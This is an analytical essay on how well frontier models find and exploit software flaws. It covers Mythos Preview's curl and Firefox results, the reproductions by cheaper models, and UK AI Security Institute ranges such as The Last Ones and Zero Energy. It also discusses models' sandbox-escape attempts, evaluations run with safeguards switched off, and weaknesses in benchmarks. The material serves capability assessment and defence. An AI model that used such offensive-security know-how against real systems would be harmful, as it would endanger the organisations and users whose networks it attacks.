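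AISLE responded to the criticism of its first test by building a simple scanner. Fort explained in *System Over Model* that a cheap model first writes notes on a file, then looks for bugs, then challenges its findings over several rounds while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Given the whole FreeBSD file, six models found the bug in 13 of 18 runs and correctly ignored the patched version in 17 of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had reported a flaw in the patched function every time in the first experiment, never did so when run in the scanner.

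Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel. It produced hundreds of findings, and his team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of AI coding assistants. Some of these were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same part of the system as CVE-2026-4747, and AISLE privately reported another that appeared to be 26 years old. The model fees for all this work were less than $100.

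Fort's results are good evidence that cheap models can find new bugs in a large codebase. They are weaker evidence that these models can match Mythos, because Fort knew about the FreeBSD bug when he validated the scanner, did not say how many of the reviewed findings were false, and did not report finding the OpenBSD bug.

#### The comparison nobody could make

None of these companies tried to build a working exploit, although Anthropic claimed the biggest advance in exploitation. Anthropic wrote in its post that Opus 4.6 was already very good at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. Schneier also distinguished between the two skills, and thought the difference gave defenders a temporary advantage because they have to find a flaw to fix it but don't have to exploit it.

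The experiments also lacked a comparison with Mythos Preview. If a model misses a bug in all eight runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 30% per run. Anthropic gave the total number of runs but not how many covered the file with the OpenBSD bug, so nobody outside the company knew how often Mythos found the bug when it examined that file. If Mythos also missed it most of the time, a cheaper model with more attempts might do as well. To settle this, someone would have to give Mythos and a public model the same code, tools and budget, and count the true and false reports from each.

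Semgrep later ran a limited comparison of this kind, using Mythos inside Anthropic's product Claude Security. The test covered one type of flaw, in which a website lets users open other people's records by changing an ID number. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found, below an open model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep cautioned that it had graded Mythos by a different method and that Claude Security looks for many types of flaw at once.

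In his June post, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Semgrep's later result supports his claim for one type of web flaw. The April reproductions don't establish it for operating systems, because they didn't measure Mythos.

### Who benefits from each conclusion

All three companies that tested other models sell products that their results made more attractive. AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so it gains if buyers believe that the system matters more than the model. In June 2026 it launched a version that customers can run on their own computers. Semgrep recommended using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before asking a model about it, and admitted that this result was "not unwelcome to Semgrep". Vidoc Security concluded that companies need outside AI security tools, which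 it sells.

Anthropic gains if customers conclude that a cheaper model with good scaffolding can't do the same work as Mythos Preview. It set the price of Mythos Preview for Glasswing participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Few customers would pay that much if they thought the cheaper option would work as well.

Schneier may also have had an interest. The review on the Effective Altruism Forum says that he "apparently" advises AISLE, based on LinkedIn, and that AISLE's research was his main evidence when he called Mythos marketing hype in a video. The advisory role remains unconfirmed, and AISLE's press releases through October 2026 don't announce it. Bouček (2026), in *Bruce Schneier*, mentions only that AISLE co-hosted a June event in Prague where Schneier spoke with AISLE's co-founder, Jaya Baloo.

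If Schneier was advising AISLE in April, he should have said so when he cited its work. But readers can judge the experiment without relying on his word or Fort's, because AISLE published its prompts and the models' answers. Critics could see from this material how much help the models had received.

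## What Mythos found in curl, Firefox and other software

The companies that tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings in April had no access to Mythos Preview, but some maintainers received its reports on their own code and had to decide which ones needed a fix. The two best-documented results look contradictory, because Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl and 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

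### AI bug reports to curl before Mythos

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and most phones, cars and servers contain it. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, spent much of 2025 complaining in public about worthless bug reports written by AI. curl paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and he suspected that people were sending in whatever a chatbot told them in the hope of a payout. He told LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, that about one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but that the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30.

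In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. About 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. At that rate, the team had to reject 19 reports for every genuine one, which would take at least 28 hours (19 reports × 3 people × 30 minutes). Some team members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. Stenberg ended the payments on February 1, 2026.

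Other people were already using AI on curl with much better results. Google's Big Sleep agent found a real vulnerability in August 2025. The next month, security researcher Joshua Rogers sent over 200 suspected problems that he had found mostly with ZeroPath's scanner, and Stanislav Fort sent more from AISLE. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) explained one reason these tools found so much. Conventional analyzers need a compiled version of the program, and curl can be compiled in so many combinations that they miss some of its code. The AI tools read all of the code without compiling it. They could also use information about how other software was supposed to behave. One found that curl, when using an old file-transfer protocol called TFTP, never checked that later packets came from the server it had first contacted, so someone else could insert their own data.

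By mid-October the team had worked through 809 suspected issues from the two companies' tools. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote that about 15% of them, or roughly 120, were confirmed as problems and fixed.

The reports from strangers improved in March 2026. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos until April, so most of the people sending these reports must have been using other models.

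### One vulnerability in curl

Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone else with access scanned curl and sent him the results on May 6. The model had analyzed 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives about limitations already described in curl's documentation, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that weren't security problems, with hardly any false positives.

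In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg called Anthropic's launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more CVEs. He conceded that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other code. He objected to the idea that Mythos was special, but wrote that all modern AI models were good at finding security flaws and that projects that didn't use them were leaving the flaws for attackers.

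Anthropic later scanned curl with a service called OSS Scanner, which in September found a flaw that the curl team graded high severity, the first at that level since October 2023. It was a use-after-free, like the bugs o3 had found in the Linux kernel. When a program uploads data over HTTP/2, a malicious server can interrupt the transfer and get its own data into memory that curl has already released, including an address that curl follows to run code. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult and that most attempts would only crash the program. Still, the team brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

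The next batch from OSS Scanner was much less impressive. Stenberg recounted in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5, of which the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. The team classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had recently tightened its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why it confirmed so few. Anthropic apparently hasn't said which model OSS Scanner uses, so neither the September flaw nor the November batch is evidence for or against Mythos.

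Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, took the May result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found every flaw in curl that Mythos could have found (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*). Later counts show that curl still had many flaws, though not whether Mythos could have found them. In *curl up 2026 summary*, written in late May, Stenberg (2026) expected the year's total to reach thirty CVEs by midyear. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026. The project had published 188 in its whole history up to May.

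Some of the fifty may be in code written after the Mythos scan, but probably not most, since curl is an old program that changes gradually. AISLE's tools had led to 35 published curl CVEs by the fall, more than any other group had found. The Mythos scan therefore almost certainly missed many flaws, or left them out as too uncertain to report. That supports Stenberg's low opinion of the scan, but it is weaker evidence about the model, because nobody knows what more scans would have found.

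### 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had much more control over how it used Mythos. It built its AI search on top of Firefox's large existing system for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Many virtual machines each received one file, with instructions to find a bug in it and write a test case that triggered the bug. The system discarded suspected bugs that the model couldn't reproduce. Engineers then removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was and wrote the fixes.

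One of the simpler bugs, which fuzzers had missed for years, was in how Firefox handled HTML tables. A table cell can span several rows, and setting its span to zero makes it continue to the bottom. Firefox stored the number of rows in a field that couldn't hold a value above 65,535. It limited the number a page could set, but a page could get around the limit by setting zero and then adding more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed the field.

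Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Bruce Schneier, who had called the Mythos launch a PR play two weeks earlier, described this as "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. The 180 were real flaws that needed fixing, but Mozilla usually assigns the rating from the type of memory error and doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use the bug. Even a usable bug is rarely enough by itself to take over the browser, because Firefox runs each site in a sandbox and an attacker needs another bug to get out. When Mythos looked for ways out of the sandbox, Mozilla let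 it assume that the attacker had already taken over the process inside.

The count of 271 also excludes some of what Mythos found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
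| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three estimates come from Mozilla's statement that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. On that basis, Mythos accounted for about 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%.

Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs, and it didn't expect future models to discover entirely new kinds of vulnerability. It argued that people had designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it. Stenberg had likewise noticed that AI tools found new examples of familiar mistakes in curl. These observations temper talk of superhuman hacking, but a familiar kind of bug can do as much damage as a new one. No human team had found these 271 bugs, and some bugs in Mozilla's sample were 15 or 20 years old.

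Mozilla's logs showed that Mythos tried many times to escape Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior, and failed. Researchers had previously escaped the sandbox this way, and Mozilla had responded by locking the prototypes in the browser's most privileged process.

Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it wasn't a neutral judge. But it published 12 of the bug reports months earlier than it normally would, and outsiders can inspect them.

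### Why the results differ

| | curl | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Transfers data | Displays web pages and runs their code |
| Earlier checks without AI | Years of fuzzing, several paid audits | Decades of fuzzing and security review |
| Earlier AI scanning | Several tools over eight to ten months | Claude Opus 4.6, from February |
| Use of Mythos | One scan by an outsider | Many parallel searches by Mozilla |
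| How the AI findings were checked | Rereading the source code | Running a test case |

Firefox's attack surface, the parts of the program that an outsider's data can reach, is much larger than curl's. Firefox has to interpret whatever a website sends, including programs, and its parts interact in complicated ways. One bug Mozilla published required several rare conditions to occur together in distant parts of the browser. curl handles many protocols, but its job is narrower.

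Firefox had also been carefully audited, so careful auditing, the usual explanation for curl's good result, can't explain the difference between the two. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that Firefox was a good test for AI because people had examined it so closely for decades.

Earlier AI scanning probably explains more. Several companies' tools had scanned curl before Mythos did, while Firefox had been scanned less. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Opus 4.6 had scanned nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, of which 22 described security bugs. But people confirmed about fifty vulnerabilities in curl after May, so the earlier tools hadn't come close to finding them all.

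Effort was probably the most important difference. Mozilla tuned its prompts, ran searches in parallel and had more than 100 people contributing code to the project, while curl got one scan. Effort also makes it harder to compare models within Firefox. Mythos found more than twelve times as many vulnerabilities as the first Opus 4.6 scan, but Mozilla had built its own search system between the two. Mozilla said that Opus 4.6 also found an "impressive amount" with the new system, but didn't give a number.

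Reports from other Glasswing partners are less detailed. As Epoch AI summarizes them, Cloudflare said Mythos produced few false positives and could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, also reported that Mythos could combine bugs this way. It said AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's, so that result can't be attributed to Mythos alone.

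### The surge in CVEs

Epoch AI looked for a broader effect by counting CVEs rated high or critical at 21 organizations that had used Mythos through Glasswing. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow, since CVEs often appear some time after a vulnerability is discovered. Its count stops in May, but the curl totals suggest that the increase continued into the fall, at least for one heavily scanned project.

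CVEs are also an uneven measure. curl gives each vulnerability its own CVE, while Mozilla grouped 316 bugs that it had found internally in Firefox 150, by all methods, into three. Counting CVEs would therefore miss nearly all of the increase at Mozilla.

The larger problem is that the organizations got a new model and a lot more computing at the same time. They had usage credits from Anthropic, and OpenAI was supporting similar work through a program called Daybreak. More searching finds more bugs even if the model stays the same. If an older model has a 10% chance of finding any given bug each time it scans a program, one scan would find about 10% of the bugs and five scans would find about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). That is about four times as many bugs without changing models, a bigger increase than Epoch AI recorded in May.

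Some increase would have happened without Mythos. Firefox's monthly security fixes had already passed 60 in February and March, and curl's reports had doubled before the launch. Epoch AI didn't compare the 21 organizations with similar ones that had no access to Mythos, which would have helped separate the model's effect from the general rise. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that nobody could say how much better it was than earlier models on a fixed budget.

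The answer to that question depends heavily on price, since Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. If both models use the same number of tokens per scan, five Opus scans cost as much as one Mythos scan. In the example above, Mythos would have to find more than 41% of the bugs in one scan to beat five Opus scans. The example treats every bug as equally hard to find, which understates Mythos's advantage if a weaker model would miss some bugs no matter how many scans it ran. Five scans also produce more false reports, which people have to check.

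A test at equal budget would therefore have to count the cost of people's time as well as computing. Both models would start from unpatched code, so that neither was limited to bugs the other had missed, and maintainers would grade the reports without knowing which model had written them. Mozilla could already do much of this, because its system makes it easy to swap models and the source code of Firefox 149 still contains most of the bugs it fixed in version 150.

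## Cyber benchmarks and simulated networks: how realistic the tests are

curl and Firefox are real programs, but neither project published a comparison of Mythos and another model on the same code with the same budget. Standard tests make such comparisons easy. They are also less realistic, because someone built the target for the test and usually nobody is defending it.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview

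The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after their release, evaluated Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the first of which is a set of capture-the-flag tasks in four tiers (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert). Recent models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper ones. Mythos solved expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs. No model had solved any expert tasks before April 2025.

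A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time. To see whether a model could combine skills, the institute used The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Practitioners helped make this test. The security company SpecterOps advertises its ranges on a page titled *Cyber Ranges for AI*, where the institute thanks the company for designing and building the networks used in the institute's research.

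Mythos was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the failure doesn't show how it would handle the industrial equipment.

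The institute acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The network was small, and the intruder already had access to it when the attack began. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems without human help, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

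Davi Ottenheimer, who had complained about how little of Anthropic's system card concerned security, emphasized the same gaps. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he wrote that a student with Metasploit could have taken over this sort of lab target since 2008. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's figure of 20 hours for a human, though the figure is only an estimate. His broader point was that Mythos succeeded where there were no defenses, and the institute had said almost the same thing.

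### What three successes in ten attempts mean

If Mythos has a 30% chance of taking over the network each time it tries, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). On the institute's range, a failed attempt uses up only tokens, so the 97% figure is the relevant one for a patient attacker. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert someone, who can shut the attacker out permanently. The figures in the table apply only if each attempt is independent of the others.

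| Situation | Chance of taking over the network |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% |
| Ten attempts, and nobody notices the failures | 97% |
| Repeated attempts, and defenders stop the attacker after 1 failure in 10 | 81% |
| Repeated attempts, and defenders stop the attacker after half of failures | 46% |
| Repeated attempts, and defenders stop the attacker after any failure | 30% |

The same model could therefore be a near-certain threat to an unmonitored network and a much smaller one to a network with an alert security team. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the 30% rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

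Some developers count an exercise as solved if the model succeeds once in many attempts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs each of its capture-the-flag exercises 16 times and reports the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving each exercise on any attempt would score about 72%. If OpenAI measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% this way, the model's average success rate per attempt could have been anywhere from 11%, if all the exercises were equally hard for it, to 76%, if it always solved some exercises and never solved the others. Readers therefore can't tell from the score how likely the model is to succeed in a single attempt. The institute's averages avoid this problem because they count every attempt.

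### The hardest range, in December 2026

In April the AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring, tools that detect attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response. On December 1 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, the first time the institute used it.

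| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | Failed | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Failed | – |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak route that the designers had left for models to find. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines, for corporate work, management and research. The network encrypted or signed its internal traffic, reserved a dedicated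 workstation for administrators and ran endpoint protection, software that looks for attacks on each machine.

The models started on a Kali Linux machine with no login details. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the institute had allowed for one attempt at the much easier Last Ones.

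The most quoted figure, 5 hours and 18 minutes for $50, comes from the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months it took to build the range. That compares building a test with passing it, and a human attacker wouldn't have needed five months either.

#### Whether the institute had added defenders

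By December the institute had added automated defenses, including endpoint protection, but still had no person or AI system monitoring or responding to alerts. The institute said the results therefore didn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

Other conditions also favored the models. The institute had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets to make them harder to steal, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. That may have mattered in a test about recovering a password. The software lacked patches released since September. The network had no cloud services, real users or old clutter, although Thesis9 notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in as well as less to search.

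The institute also misconfigured the network's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. The institute said the models effectively started with a foothold. In the next version, it plans to test starting from outside the network and starting from inside separately.

These gaps limit what the result can show about real companies, but they don't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did, because all three faced the same network with the same faults. The comparison isn't perfect, since the institute said Sol might have succeeded with more time, tokens or different prompting. Even so, few people who had dismissed the April result because the target was undefended would have predicted that models would beat a hardened one by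 December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in twelve runs make it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra would beat this network at least 78% of the time. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they don't show how many other networks it could beat. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the view of the NCSC, which helped design the test, that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC's rough judgment was that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, though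 detection would help only if they responded in time.

### The Firefox test without a sandbox

The test that drew the most criticism was one of Anthropic's own, reported in the system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and had it try to write exploits in five trials per category, 250 in all. The target was a stand-alone copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine in a program that imitated the part of the browser that runs web pages but lacked the sandbox and several other protections. Mythos gained full control over what code ran in 181 trials (72.4%) and partial control in another 29.

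flyingpenguin has the most detailed attack on this result. Ottenheimer objected that the target wasn't really Firefox, that another model had found the bugs, and that Mozilla had already fixed them in Firefox 148. He is right that 72.4% isn't the chance of breaking into someone's browser, where the patches and the sandbox would be in place.

His best point came from the system card. When Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs from the collection, the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Anthropic wrote that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". So the 181 working Firefox exploits that Anthropic advertised were mostly repeated attacks on two flaws rather than 181 different ways into the browser.

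The two figures measure different things. The first is how often Mythos could complete an exploit when the collection contained a good bug, and the second, 4.4%, is how often it could do so with only the harder ones. Ottenheimer treated the second as the model's real exploitation ability, but a real attacker who had the whole collection would also choose the two good bugs. An attacker who had only one randomly chosen bug would be much closer to the second situation.

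The test is still useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same weakened target. According to the system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recognized the two best bugs but couldn't turn them into exploits, a difference the missing sandbox can't explain. Ottenheimer dismissed the difference as "mechanical follow-through", but Anthropic had claimed the biggest advance in turning bugs into exploits, and AISLE's cheap models never had to do that.

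For the same reason, Mythos 5.1's later score of 245 out of 250 on this test doesn't by itself show that the model can exploit a wider range of bugs. It could have become more reliable at exploiting the same two bugs. A test that counts how many different bugs a model can exploit would be more informative.

### Whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public soon after Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, and the two models looked about equal on the institute's tests. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert capture-the-flag tasks and Mythos 68.6%. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts. Skeptics concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated, since a comparable model was already on sale and nothing terrible had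 happened.

The results were too close to rank the models, because two successes in ten and three in ten are statistically indistinguishable. The institute had also scored Mythos at 73% on expert tasks in its first report, so the gap between Mythos's scores in the two reports was larger than the gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The AI Security Institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one, which Epoch AI calls the April version. A newer version that the institute tested later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Two equally good models could differ by three or more completions on that range in about a quarter of such comparisons, so Cooling Tower is better evidence of a gap. People who said that Mythos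 and GPT-5.5 were equal and people who said that Mythos was ahead were sometimes talking about different versions of Mythos.

Saturation caused more of the confusion. A test is saturated when the best models score near its maximum, so their scores no longer show which is more capable. Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Mythos and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on the subset that Anthropic ran, although Mythos was much better at writing exploits. Anthropic said that Cybench was no longer informative enough about its best models.

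Mythos Preview outperformed GPT-5.5 on harder tests, but by very different margins. On ExploitBench, which leaves the standard defenses on, Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview wrote about 30% more exploits than GPT-5.5. ExploitGym covers a broader mix of software, and its main results come from runs with the standard defenses off. Mythos Preview's advantage may therefore have been larger when it had to get around defenses, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

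The startup XBOW compared Mythos and GPT-5.5 on websites. Mythos did much better when both had to find flaws by reading the code without probing the live site. XBOW called Mythos "a major advance", but thought GPT-5.5, which was far cheaper to run, would be the better choice for most purposes. Both sides of the dispute could cite this result, because Mythos was stronger at the hardest tasks but a buyer would have lost little by choosing GPT-5.5 for much everyday security work.

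### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index of cyber ability. Few models have scores on every test, so a simple average would favor models tested only on the easy ones. An index like this avoids that problem by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the index scores of the best models since early 2025.

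By that measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the index is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than that it was exactly four months ahead of GPT-5.5.

The index involves many judgment calls. Epoch AI read some of the scores off published charts. It combined tests that count every attempt with tests that give credit for a single success, in 12 or 16 attempts on OpenAI's tests and in eight on one of Anthropic's. It also chose what to count as a perfect score on flawed tests. ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities, but its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of them could be exploited in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. This raised Mythos's score from 17% to about 27%. Epoch AI said that its conclusions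 would be much the same with any cap above 50%.

Much of the jump came from four sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the institute's ranges, and an Anthropic test on 405 cryptocurrency contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos succeeded on all 405, but the thefts were public, so training data may have included accounts of some of them.

Nearly all of the 15 tests in the index measure exploitation or attacks on prepared networks. Only one concerns defense, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code. Combining the tests doesn't fill gaps they all share. The index is useful for judging how fast models are improving at these tasks, but a model could score far above the trend and still be detected quickly in a monitored network.

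### Answers that models may already know

Developers and outside researchers now replace tests almost as fast as models beat them. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the AI security-testing firm Armadin, whose agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater's firm sells testing, but the scores support his view.

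ExploitBench showed a clear gap between Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the spring, but it stopped being useful in September, when OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 39.0% on the replacement set of 20 newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

The fall from 100% to 39% fits OpenAI's worry that Astra had seen the older answers in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such exposure as a way for tests to overstate ability. But the newer flaws may also be harder, and with only 20 of them, a few difficult ones would lower the score considerably. A score of 39% on recent browser flaws is still impressive, and it may be more relevant to attackers than the 100%, because they usually have to move quickly after a flaw becomes public, before anyone has written a guide to exploiting it.

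Researchers have tried several ways to keep the answers away from models. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws whose solutions had never been public, and describes other projects that run models in live hacking competitions or check the models' logs for signs that they looked up the answer. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium, 39% of Hard and none of the Elite challenges. It did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that human ratings of difficulty are a poor guide to how hard a challenge will be for a model.

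### Tests that make models look weaker than they are

Practitioners mostly complain that tests overstate models' capabilities. Tests can also understate them, which is the more dangerous error when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Small token budgets are a common cause. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps, and the institute saw no sign of a limit. Mythos was also still improving at 100 million tokens.

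In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in several other fields. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, and newer models usually made better use of large compute budgets. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore miss more of a model's ability with each generation. They recommended publishing results across a range of budgets, which would show what users with different resources could do, from an amateur on a low budget to a government on a high one.

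The institute's own forecasts illustrate the problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the institute's estimate of the longest tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Mythos and GPT-5.5 did much better than the revised trend predicted, even though the runs were limited to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what a model gets on The Last Ones.

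The method of McFadyen and colleagues favors the models in one way, because in the cyber tests they received feedback on whether they had succeeded and could keep trying if they hadn't. This is realistic for an exploit, since an attacker can see whether it worked. It is less realistic for a search through stolen files, where nobody tells the attacker which document matters.

Scaffolding can matter as much as budget. Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how well they attacked a simulated network. Mythos came first with 80 points and was the only model to take over the network without stolen login details. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that adding attack software to Sonnet overturned the order. A ranking of models without such software can therefore understate the threat from a cheap model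 that anyone can buy.

Refusals can hide almost all of a model's ability in a test. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work in OpenAI's tests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved defenders, answered 95%. If both models could complete 60% of the tasks they attempted, Sol would score about 1% and the Cyber version 57%, despite equal skill.

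The institute tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off because testing with them on would have revealed very little about the models' skill. The results show what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards, stolen it or received special access. Critics who object to this method are right that the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do with the public version.

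For these reasons the institute called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for that network, where better scaffolding or a human guide could only have helped. It is less convincing for companies in general, because a score on a range without defenders can understate the model's skill and still overstate how well it would do in a monitored network.

### Adding defenders who react

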